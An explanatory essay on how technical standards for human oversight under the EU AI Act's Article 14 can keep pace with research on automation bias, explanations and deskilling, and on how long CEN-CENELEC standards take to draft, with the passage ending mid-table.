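# How technical standards can keep up with research on human oversight of AI

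## Human oversight, technical standards and the law that joins them

Human oversight of AI means the arrangements that let people monitor an AI system, interpret its output, and disregard, override or stop it. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires such oversight for the systems it classes as high-risk. The Act states this requirement in general terms, and its drafters relied on technical standards for the detail. These standards are documents in which committees of experts set out how to design, test or run something. The experts depend on research into how people behave when a machine advises them, and that research is still changing.

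The European Commission's *Employment* page, part of its guidance on the Act, gives the example of a software product that ranks job applicants. The software compares their CVs, skills and past placements with a job description or earlier hiring data, and produces scores, a "top 5" list or labels such as "high fit". Recruiters use these to draw up a shortlist and can override them. The Commission still classifies the tool as high-risk because the ranking is a primary input to the decision and could lower the rank of candidates of a certain gender or candidates with disabilities.

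The legal basis is Annex III of the Act, which covers systems intended "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *AI Act Documents*). According to Hayes Solicitors' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidelines on High-Risk AI*, the Commission considers that such a system stays in the same risk class even if an HR manager signs off on the final hire. Software that only sorts incoming CVs into a searchable database or books interviews is not high-risk, because it has no material influence on who gets the job.

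The recruiter must be able to overrule the ranking, and the company's engineers want to know what to build. They don't know whether a button marked "ignore this ranking" would be enough, whether the screen should hide the score until the recruiter has read the CV, or whether anyone has to check that recruiters catch bad rankings in practice. According to the law firm White & Case's summary, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), a July 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk rules for employment systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 to give businesses longer to work with standards and guidelines, many of them unfinished.

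### What Article 14 requires, and of whom

Under the Act, the company is the provider, which develops a system and places it on the market. The employer or recruitment agency is the deployer, which uses the system under its own authority. Article 14, "Human oversight", mostly concerns how the provider designs the system.

The first paragraph of *Article 14*, in the consolidated text on the European Commission's website, requires providers to design high-risk systems, including with "appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that people can oversee them effectively for as long as they are in use. The second paragraph says this oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including those from reasonably foreseeable misuse, and particularly those that remain after the Act's other requirements have been applied. For the ranking tool, that would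 include any discrimination that remained after the checks on its data.

Under paragraph 3, the measures depend on the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures in advance for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

The fourth paragraph has the most in it for an engineer. The system must reach the deployer in such a form that the people overseeing it can, "as appropriate and proportionate", do five things:

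- Understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so that they can detect anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance. A recruiter might need to know, for instance, that the tool handles foreign degrees badly.
- Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the output of an automated system. The Act singles out systems that supply recommendations for human decisions, and a ranking is one.
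- Interpret the output correctly. If the screen shows 82, is that a probability, a percentile or neither?
- Decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. This is the recruiter's power to overrule.
- Intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it, through a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The idea comes most naturally with machinery. For a ranked list it probably means switching the tool off and reading the applications by hand.

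Paragraph 5 applies only to remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance, so it does not concern the recruiter. It requires at least two competent people to separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it, which is the only number Article 14 sets. There is an exception for policing, migration, border control and asylum where Union or national law treats the rule as disproportionate.

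Elsewhere the provider has to work out how much is enough, and some of the five abilities are far easier to check than others. An auditor can see whether an override button exists, but Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) point out in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that it is much harder to define when oversight is "effective", when an overseer recognises automation bias, or when someone understands a system's limits well enough. They warn that without concrete standards virtually any arrangement could count as compliant. The wording on automation bias adds to the difficulty, because the provider must enable recruiters to stay aware of the tendency, which is arguably a lower requirement than showing that they resist it. A warning on the login screen might be enough to meet it.

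Article 26, as given on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, sets out the duties of the deployer, in this case the employer. The employer must use the system according to its instructions and assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". It must also monitor the system in operation. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk of the kind the Act defines, it must tell the provider or distributor and the authorities, and suspend use. It must keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell applicants that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them. The employer remains free to organise its own staff and resources when carrying out the provider's oversight measures.

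The division of duties between provider and deployer is harder to apply in practice than it looks on paper. A recruiter with three hundred applications to clear by noon may have a working override button but no time to use it. The provider could have anticipated this and included a pace limit in the instructions as a measure for the deployer to implement. The employer, as deployer, would then have had to follow it. Without such an instruction, the employer still owes the recruiter the necessary support, but it is unclear how many applications per hour that would mean.

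### Standards and the people who write them

A technical standard sets rules or characteristics for a product, process or service. A recognised body publishes it once its experts reach consensus, and compliance is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. The main international bodies for AI standards are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Their European counterparts are CEN and CENELEC, along with ETSI for telecommunications, and each country has a national standards body. In June 2021 CEN and CENELEC set up a joint technical committee for AI, JTC 21. This committee drafts the standards for the AI Act, according to the European Commission's questions and answers on standards.

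*Standard Setting* (Pouget, Holtman and Emborg, 2023) describes how the committee works. Its experts come through the national bodies, and CEN and CENELEC do not pay them. The national bodies gather comments on each complete draft and later vote on the final text. Companies, public authorities and civil society groups can all join a national committee, typically for a fee. The Commission requests the standards and sends officials to the meetings, but it does not write the standards. A psychologist who has run a good experiment on recruiters would therefore have to apply through her national body and give her time, or persuade a committee member to read her paper.

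European committees often save work by adopting ISO and IEC texts in whole or in part, but they have found this harder with the AI Act. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, observes that the international documents tend to protect the objectives of the organisation using AI, while the Act is about risks to individuals. In the hiring case, the international documents would address the employer's risk of ending up with a poor recruit, whereas the Act would address the risk that the software wrongly puts an applicant at the bottom of the list.

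These standards get their legal role from the New Legislative Framework, a method the EU has long used for product safety. As the OECD's *Making digital regulation work* (2025) explains, legislation under this method contains only essential requirements, and industry experts supply the specifics in voluntary standards. Essential requirements, such as Article 14, are binding goals without technical detail.

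Three terms describe the link between the two layers. A harmonised standard is a European standard that CEN, CENELEC or ETSI writes at the Commission's request to give technical detail to essential requirements. Citation means that the Commission publishes the standard's reference in the Official Journal of the EU after checking the finished text against the law. Citation creates a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities and courts presume that a product which meets the standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A provider may instead work directly from the Act, as Pouget and colleagues note, but it then does not get the presumption.

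The European Commission's current request for AI standards, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), lists ten subjects, the fifth of which is human oversight, and instructs CEN and CENELEC to cover every element of Article 14. Each standard must include an Annex Z that matches its clauses to the provisions of the Act, so that readers can tell how far the presumption of conformity extends. The request covers Articles 9 to 15, on the design of high-risk systems, and two further articles on quality management and conformity assessment, but not Article 26. A cited standard could therefore answer many of the engineers' questions but help little with the recruiter's deadline, except through what it requires the provider to write in the instructions.

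Pouget and colleagues think the AI committee is unlikely to produce figures like those in food safety, where experts can fix a maximum lead content in parts per million and any competent laboratory can test for it. They argue that AI systems are too diverse and that nobody has decades of experience with them. The Joint Research Centre also doubts that anyone can prescribe the right oversight measures for every system in advance. It expects clear requirements on how providers select, implement and test their measures, leading to outcomes that others can verify. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (October 2025) announced exceptional measures to make the key AI standards available by the fourth quarter of 2026.

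### Which level of knowledge the law expects

Lawmakers who refer to technical knowledge have to choose how current that knowledge must be. German law distinguishes three levels, and the usual authority for them is a 1978 decision about a nuclear reactor. In December 1972 the authorities granted a first partial construction permit for a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, and the owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued. An administrative court thought that parliament should have written more concrete criteria into the Atomic Energy Act, so the case went to the Federal Constitutional Court, which upheld the Act. *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the English translation of the decision, sets out the formulas a legislature can use to refer to technical knowledge.

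The least demanding level refers to the generally accepted rules of technology. An authority or court then only has to find out what most practitioners think, which is fairly easy, but the judges noted that this criterion lags behind developing technology. The next level, the state of the art, does not depend on general recognition or confirmation in practice. It therefore stays closer to current developments, but authorities and courts find it harder to establish the relevant facts. The Atomic Energy Act went further and required precautions in line with the state of science and technology, which also takes existing scientific knowledge into account.

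Suppose researchers show convincingly that recruiters using the ranking tool catch more bad rankings if they write down their own view before the score appears. Under the third formula, the finding would matter as soon as it was sound science. Under the second, it would matter once leading developers had a workable version, even if most of the industry had never tried it. Under the first, a provider could wait until most practitioners treated the measure as normal.

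Article 8 of the AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 8* page, requires high-risk systems to comply with Article 14 and the articles around it in the light of the "generally acknowledged state of the art" in AI and related fields. "State of the art" sounds like the second German level, but "generally acknowledged" adds the recognition that the Kalkar judges associated with the first. The Commission's standardisation request similarly defines the state of the art by reference to consolidated findings that are "accepted as good practice in technology", and says this does not necessarily include the latest research if that is still experimental or technically immature. On that definition, the Act sits somewhere between the first and second German levels and clearly below the third, so the imagined finding about recruiters would not count on the day it was published.

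Some caution is needed because the definition is addressed to the standards bodies and is not part of the Act, and German categories do not bind anyone who interprets EU law. The Commission's plain-language summary of Article 8, which has no legal force, refers to "the latest developments in AI technology". A provider that took this phrase literally would hold itself to a much stricter test.

The Kalkar judges accepted vague wording because they thought rigid rules would hold back both technical development and safety. They thought an open formula gave "dynamic protection of fundamental rights", because authorities and courts could apply it in light of new knowledge. The AI Act keeps the open formula in the law but leaves much of the detail to standards committees, whose published texts stay fixed until someone revises them. Under Recital 121 of the Act (also in artificialintelligenceact.eu's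 *AI Act Documents*), harmonised standards are "normally expected to reflect the state of the art". Pouget and colleagues add that the legislator expects standards to be updated when the state of the art changes.

Suppose the company builds its override screen exactly as a cited standard prescribes, and two years later several studies find that recruiters using such screens approve nearly every bad ranking. Article 14 still requires effective oversight, and the standard still prescribes the same screen. Research, standards and law change at different speeds, which raises the question of what happens when they conflict.

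## What research says about human overseers, and how fast it changes

A committee that writes a clause about override screens assumes that the research behind it will still hold when companies apply the clause, perhaps years later. Some findings about people who supervise machines have barely changed since the 1980s, so the assumption is reasonable for them. Others have shifted between one review and the next. When a finding changes, the committee has to reopen its text, which is harder than correcting the research in a new paper.

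### Findings that have held for decades

Psychologists studied pilots and plant operators long before anyone sold software for ranking job applicants. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) recounts Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that automation leaves people with monitoring, the job they do worst. People watching a system that rarely fails become less likely to notice a failure the longer they watch.

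Overseers can also rely too much on the machine's answer. In 2010 Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military. According to the summary in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they separated complacency, a general tendency to rely on the automation, from bias, which is adopting its advice without an independent check. They explained both by how people divide limited attention. If they are right, a recruiter checks the ranking less because checking competes with the rest of the job, and a reminder on the screen does not free up any attention for checking.

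Researchers distinguish two kinds of error. An error of commission is following a tool's wrong advice, such as shortlisting a weak applicant whom it ranked first. An error of omission is missing a problem because the tool did not flag it, as when a recruiter never opens the application of a good candidate ranked 180th. An override button is not much help in the second case because nothing prompts the recruiter to press it.

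Kate Goddard and colleagues reviewed the clinical evidence in 2012 and proposed measuring errors of commission by counting the cases in which a clinician first judged correctly, then switched to a wrong answer after seeing the system's advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rate in the studies they reviewed was between 6% and 11%. David Lyell and Enrico Coiera pooled the results of many studies in a later meta-analysis and found that wrong advice raised the likelihood of a wrong clinical judgement by 26%.

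Lyell and Coiera also found that people made significantly more of these errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) calls this result paradoxical. The company that sells the ranking tool should therefore expect recruiters to catch a smaller share of its mistakes as the tool improves.

Rosbach and colleagues tested whether the older result holds for image-reading AI. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's prediction. The predictions improved the estimates overall, but the experts also abandoned correct judgements for wrong ones at a rate of about 7%. That is within the range from the 2012 review, even though the technology was new and nobody had run such a test in pathology.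 A time limit on half of the images made these errors larger but not more frequent. The sample is small and the task narrow, so the study is persuasive mainly because it agrees with the earlier work.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise concludes that automation bias persists with new AI tools, and adds that its strength seems to depend on the task, the interface and the overseer's accountability. It cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-suggested annotations. People corrected fewer wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra effort, and when they viewed AI favourably.

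The direction of the effect has replicated many times, but its size has not settled. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with the help of what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These results and the 7% from pathology measure different things, so they do not contradict each other, but they show that a single number would mean little in a standard.

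### Doctors who received deliberately wrong advice

Until recently, most of this evidence came from studies of alarms, checklists and image readers. A trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, studied doctors using a chatbot. All 44 had completed 20 hours of training on what large language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o. The researchers left the recommendations unaltered for half of the doctors and inserted errors into three of the six for the other half.

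About 70% of the participants consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician. Three assessors who did not know which group each doctor was in scored the reasoning. Doctors with unaltered advice averaged 84.9% and those with flawed advice averaged 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Doctors with flawed advice also got their first-choice diagnosis right less often, by 18.3 percentage points after adjustment. If the flawed advice lowered reasoning scores only in the three altered cases, the drop in those cases would be about twice the average drop.

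The trial shows that 20 hours of training did not make these doctors immune to flawed AI advice. It cannot show whether the training helped, because every participant received it. It also had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed advice is worse than none. On that question, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI support raised the probability of a correct decision about tenfold, while incorrect support lowered accuracy well below what participants achieved on their own.

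Errors in half of the cases are far more than any company would tolerate in a product. It is hard to tell which way this biases the result. Frequent errors give doctors more chances to become suspicious, while in ordinary use they would first see a long run of good advice, which the older research suggests lowers people's guard.

### Whether a person and an AI do better together

Article 14 relies on a person to catch the machine's errors. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024, *Nature Human Behaviour*) tests whether the two together outperform the machine alone. It covers 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023, which yielded 370 comparisons.

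They measured effects with Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of the individual scores, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

The result reversed when people were better at the task than the AI. In those experiments, the combination outperformed both, with an effect size (g) of 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One research team found both patterns using the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro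 and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

The type of task also mattered. Choosing from a fixed set of options was associated with losses (−0.27). Open-ended creation, such as writing a text, was associated with a gain of 0.19, but that gain was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Shortlisting applicants is a choice from fixed options, and as ranking tools improve, the recruiter becomes more likely to perform worse than the tool.

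*Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the negative average disappears if one keeps only the studies from 2022 and 2023, but a second synthesis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), suggests that the problem is not fading. It uses AI agents to search for studies, extract the numbers and update the analysis as new papers appear. The table compares its October 2026 results with the earlier ones.

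| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of AI | Mostly older, non-generative systems | Generative AI only |
| Evidence | 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments | 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers |
| Person with AI, against person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Person with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 (171 effect sizes) |
| When the AI explains its output | No significant difference | Larger gain over the person alone |
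| When person and AI divide the work | No significant difference | Better results on both comparisons |

The two averages agree although the studies behind them hardly overlap, so this finding is more stable than the pace of the field would suggest. But in both analyses, results varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any particular product. The findings in the last two rows changed within two years. The researchers warn that these newer associations are exploratory and do not establish causes. They also checked only 30 papers themselves at each stage of the automated process.

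The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports a contrary result from an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed people and AI models were more accurate than either alone, because people and models made different errors that cancelled out. These groups pooled several diagnoses, whereas in nearly all the experiments in the 2024 analysis, one person approved or rejected the machine's answer. Oversight may do badly partly because the overseer sees the answer before forming a view.

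These findings are not a reason to remove the recruiter, because the experiments measure accuracy, speed or quality, while Article 14 is about risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A recruiter could slightly worsen the average shortlist and still be the only one to notice that the tool marks down women who took parental leave. But a provider could not cite this research as evidence that adding a person makes the system safer.

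### People who trust the machine too little

A team can also lose accuracy when the person ignores good advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

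Aversion appears in calmer settings too. In a study of radiologists by Agarwal and colleagues, summarised in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), AI predictions failed to improve average performance because the radiologists gave them too little weight. Researchers measure this weight of advice by dividing how far a person moves from their first estimate by the distance between that estimate and the advice. A recruiter who would have given an applicant 40 points, sees the tool's 80 and settles on 60 has a weight of advice of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues note that 0.5 is generally rational when the advice is well-meant and independent of one's own estimate. They put the average at only about 0.3, and the figure for family doctors judging cancer risk with AI help at about 0.54.

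This is awkward for a standard because Article 14 names automation bias but not its opposite, unwarranted distrust of the tool. A measure that makes recruiters warier of every score would reduce automation bias but probably lead them to reject more accurate scores. Recruiters who overrode the tool at random would do well on a test that counted only how often they overrode it.

### Explanations, warnings and training

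Findings on explanations have been the least stable. Explanations are meant to help a recruiter notice when the tool has placed an applicant first for a bad reason. The 2024 meta-analysis found that they had no significant effect, and experiments since then have had mixed results.

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered difficult questions in stages. They got 37.0% right on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing its explanation, though their confidence had risen. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that explanations made people rely more on the AI's predictions without making them more accurate. People who saw only the prediction were already fairly good at telling right predictions from wrong ones. Persuasive explanations also made response times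 longer and more variable.

*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* examined misleading answers from a language model. Doctors who had received one did no better after seeing the model's reasoning, although the estimates are too imprecise to show much about the size of the effect.

By contrast, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%, without a measurable drop in how often people overrode wrong advice. The confidence interval for that increase runs from no effect to 33%. The gain was 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another. A committee might reasonably want even this small benefit.

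These results are less contradictory if explanations help only when people can check them. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's output was easy compared with doing the task alone. A recruiter can check "five years of payroll experience, page 2 of the CV" in seconds, but she has no way to check "strong match with company culture", and a fluent paragraph about culture may just make the score more convincing. If further testing supports this account, a clause requiring explanations would be too broad, and might need to be limited to explanations that people can check.

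There is less evidence on warnings and training. Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still being tested, and the second description amounts to a warning. Cadets changed their answers about half as often when they read the warning (4.6% against 8.5%). The warning made almost no difference among the public (11.4% against 11.7%).

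So a warning may work on people who have learned what it means. The comparison cannot prove that West Point's training is the reason, as the authors acknowledge. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets took it in 2025. The cadets were also much better at the task before they received any advice, scoring 77% in the practice round compared with the public's 52%, and people who know the answer have less reason to change it.

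Professional experience seems to protect people to some extent, as it did in the mammogram study. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found that training level in breast imaging had a very strong protective effect, but it included only 20 residents and recommends larger studies to confirm the result.

The best-studied remedy, described in the earlier hiring example, is to make people decide before they see the AI's recommendation. Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that such designs reduce over-reliance, but *Cybernetic and Epistemic* adds that people like and trust them less than designs that show the answer at once. A recruiter with three hundred applications could also type "fine" for each one without making a real decision. For a standard, whether the benefit lasts through months of routine work matters more than whether it appears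 in an experiment.

### Skills after working with AI

An overseer also has to remain able to do the job without the machine. In 2025 a Polish study appeared to show that doctors lose this ability quickly. Budzyń and colleagues studied four centres that had introduced AI to detect polyps during colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. The centres then used the AI in only some examinations. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI.

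The 19 doctors had an average of 28 years' experience and had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards they found one in 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), according to the summary by Zhou (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*.

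The study was observational, and Zhou lists reasons for caution. The patients before and after differed in sex and in the use of sedation, and probably in other ways that the statistical adjustment did not capture. The paper does not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which affects how much they find. The average number of adenomas per examination also fell, but not significantly. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), pointed to the workload, since the centres went from 795 colonoscopies to 1,382 over the same period. Doctors tired by the extra work might miss more adenomas whether or not they had been using AI.

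A later Norwegian trial did not find the effect. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they used AI, while they used it and after the researchers removed it. The trial measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, this share was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven inexperienced doctors, it was 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. After adjustment, neither group differed significantly between the first phase and the last. Six of the 13 doctors got worse, five improved and two stayed the same.

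Pedersen and colleagues offer an explanation that would reconcile the two studies. The Polish doctors were still using AI in their other examinations when the researchers measured them, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so the loss of skill might be temporary. The Norwegian trial may also have missed a decline. For experienced doctors, the interval for the odds of finding a polyp reaches down to 0.76 of the original level, which is compatible with a moderate decline, and some of the inexperienced doctors performed fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase. The trial paper also cites a Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI held steady over three years, although the doctors may have improved with practice over that time.

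Even the benefit of the AI varies between studies. The Norwegian trial found no benefit for experienced doctors. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on an American study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies, in which the same brand of device raised detection for doctors at every skill level.

### Three reasons the evidence keeps moving

The colonoscopy studies show the most familiar source of change, researchers learning more about people. The technology in Poland and Norway did much the same job, but better study designs and more patients changed the conclusion. This kind of change should slow as studies accumulate.

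New kinds of AI can make even a well-established result irrelevant without refuting it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes that the usual models of oversight assume a classifier that gives its output to a person, such as a ranked list of applicants. Those models don't fit an AI agent, which carries out a long series of steps on its own. A recruitment agent might work for hours, searching profiles, writing to candidates and booking interviews faster than any recruiter could follow. The recruiter could watch the overall results instead of each decision, but would then learn late about harm to a particular applicant. The UK AI Security Institute, in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, expects the quality of oversight to determine how far people can trust systems that take on such long tasks. In nearly all the experiments described above, a person received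 one piece of advice at a time and then made a decision, so the results offer little guidance on agents. Bainbridge's observation about monitoring, though over forty years old, is probably more useful.

Findings also change from one setting to another. The 2026 meta-analysis found that crowdworkers, the paid online participants many experiments rely on, benefited less from AI than other people did. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised evidence on diagnostic chatbots comes from written cases and structured tasks rather than live consultations. Langer and colleagues expect overseers to need different abilities in different jobs, such as sustained vigilance in an autonomous vehicle and training in ethical reasoning in hiring. The pathology study cannot show how far its result applies to recruitment, so a committee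 that writes one standard for every high-risk system has to decide that itself.

### What is firm enough to become a requirement

Langer and colleagues argue that reliable conclusions often need several studies, and that requirements may have to draw on good meta-analyses. A few findings meet that standard. People sometimes follow wrong advice that they would have rejected on their own, and expertise reduces this but doesn't eliminate it. People who monitor a reliable system for a long time also get worse at noticing its failures. A committee could safely forbid providers from assuming that an overseer will catch the system's errors just because she is present and qualified. It could probably also require that correcting the system take no more effort than accepting its output, though the evidence for that is narrower.

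Having overseers decide before they see the AI's recommendation is a borderline case, because experiments show an effect, but how much time it takes and how much goodwill it loses depend on the workplace. Explanations in general do not qualify, and neither does any fixed number of training hours.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, describe research on automation bias as dynamic and probably subject to considerable scientific uncertainty. They propose that harmonised standards refer to the current state of this research. They also note that the causes of automation bias include individual, motivational and organisational factors as well as the system's design. A finding about workload would therefore be of limited use in a standard that addresses only the provider's design, even if the finding were perfectly stable.

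The explanation studies show what could go wrong if a standard adopts a finding that later fails. Suppose a committee had required explanations on every screen in 2021. The best synthesis available by 2024 would have shown no benefit, and its successor by 2026 would have shown some. In the meantime, every provider would have paid to add explanations, and in products like those in the less favourable experiments, they would have left users more confident, or more reliant on the AI, without making them more accurate.

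The Polish colonoscopy result could have led to a more harmful mistake if a committee had accepted it without question and required doctors to work regularly without AI to preserve their skills. In the Norwegian trial, inexperienced doctors found polyps in 39.5% of examinations with the AI and 31.9% before they had it. If the AI caused that difference and the loss of skill was temporary or absent, the rule would have led such doctors to miss polyps in seven or eight of every hundred patients they examined without it, for no benefit. But if the Polish study is right, having no rule also harms patients when the AI is unavailable and doctors must work without it.

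## How long a standard takes to write and revise

Suppose a large study settles the borderline case of having recruiters decide before they see the tool's score. Over a year in working offices, recruiters who do this catch far more bad rankings than colleagues who see the score at once, and the benefit doesn't wear off. The study comes out on the day Commission officials start drafting a request for a standard on human oversight, which is close to ideal timing. Even so, if every stage takes the average time and the committee adopts the finding without argument, it will be a little over six years before the Commission cites a standard that contains it.

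That average comes from the Commission's evaluation of Regulation 1025/2012, the law that governs European standardisation. According to the Council of the EU's *Towards a future-proof EU Standardisation Regulation* (2025), the Commission takes 1.7 years to adopt a request, and the standards bodies take about a month to accept it. Drafting takes 3.1 years, submitting the finished text takes the standards bodies another 0.3 years, and the Commission then takes 0.9 years to cite it, for a total of 6.1 years.

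### From the request to a complete draft

CEN and CENELEC set up a temporary group for each draft request, according to CEN's 2025 report on how it applies the regulation. The group, made up of national members, partner organisations and other interested parties, sends comments to the Commission. Once the formal request arrives, CEN and CENELEC have one month to reply. CEN accepted 13 requests in 2025 and met the deadline every time. The psychologist can do little at this stage to get her subject into the request.

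The next step is the work item, the project to write a particular standard. CEN and CENELEC's shared rule-book, *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026), requires at least five national members to commit to taking part. A working group then writes the text. Its experts serve in a personal capacity, and some organisations with observer status can appoint experts alongside those from the national bodies.

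A standard is easiest to change at this stage, because nobody has agreed to anything yet, but outsiders can't see the text. The rule-book advises against sharing working documents with anyone outside the bodies that cooperate in the work. The group must circulate its drafts to its own members but doesn't have to send them to anyone else. CEN's *Drafting of European Standards up to Enquiry stage* strongly recommends that the parent committee receive at least one draft.

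The rules set no standard length for drafting. Each project has its own target dates, which its leaders may change once, and the committee can ask for a further 39 weeks. CENELEC cancels a work item that is more than four weeks late for its enquiry, but the planned dates themselves can slip much further. The AI committee's draft on logging, part of CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, went to enquiry on 28 May 2026, fifteen months after its original due date.

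### The enquiry and the last date for new research

The draft is public for 12 weeks during the enquiry, or 16 if a national member asks for an extension before the enquiry starts. Anyone with an interest may comment, according to *How are standards drafted*, a guide from SBS, which represents small businesses in standardisation. The national bodies collect the comments and also vote at this stage. CEN requires them to justify a negative vote and to confirm that the public had access to the text.

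The psychologist can now contribute to the standard without a committee seat, but she has to know that the enquiry is open. A comment that proposes a new clause will probably achieve more than one that only recommends her paper.

The technical committee must evaluate every comment and decide what to do about it, with no time limit. The committee may hold a second enquiry but not a third. It then puts a final text to a formal vote of the national members, which lasts eight weeks under the January 2026 rules. To be approved in CEN, a requested standard needs at least 55% of the votes cast, from countries with at least 65% of the combined population of all countries voting.

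By this time it is too late to add new research. Editors may correct obvious slips, and in exceptional cases the Technical Board, which supervises all the committees, may allow limited technical changes to prevent a deficient standard. The committee keeps all other comments "for the next review". In practice, the last date for new evidence is the end of the enquiry, or a little later if a committee member raises a new paper while the committee is resolving comments.

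CEN and CENELEC are now shortening these steps. Under their *Improving the EN Development Process*, the formal vote will shrink to four weeks, starting in the last quarter of 2026. From early 2027, a draft that wins its enquiry vote will normally go straight to publication, with a formal vote only if the committee agrees on technical changes. Committees can already skip the formal vote when there are no technical changes, but skipping it will become the default.

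The change saves months, but it also gives a committee a reason to turn down the psychologist's clause. The committee can publish at once if it leaves the clause for the next revision, whereas accepting it now would be a technical change and require another vote.

After publication, national bodies normally have six months to adopt the standard as their own. Meanwhile, the Commission assesses the text before citing it. Consultants working with the Commission do some of this checking earlier, while the committee is still drafting the harmonised standard.

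ISO and IEC follow a similar path without the Commission's stages at either end. Before the enquiry, they normally also send a committee draft to national bodies for comment, which gives researchers who know someone on a national committee another chance to contribute. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* reached that stage on 20 December 2024. New ISO/IEC rules took effect on 5 October 2026, as scheduled. Hamaoka (濱岡, 2026), a Japanese member of the team that maintains the rules, lists the changes that affect timing, including a 36-month limit for projects to reach the approval stage and the cancellation of preliminary projects after 24 months.

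| Stage | Time under the rules | Average in 2024 | ISO/IEC equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission prepares the request | Outside CEN and CENELEC's rules | 1.7 years | None |
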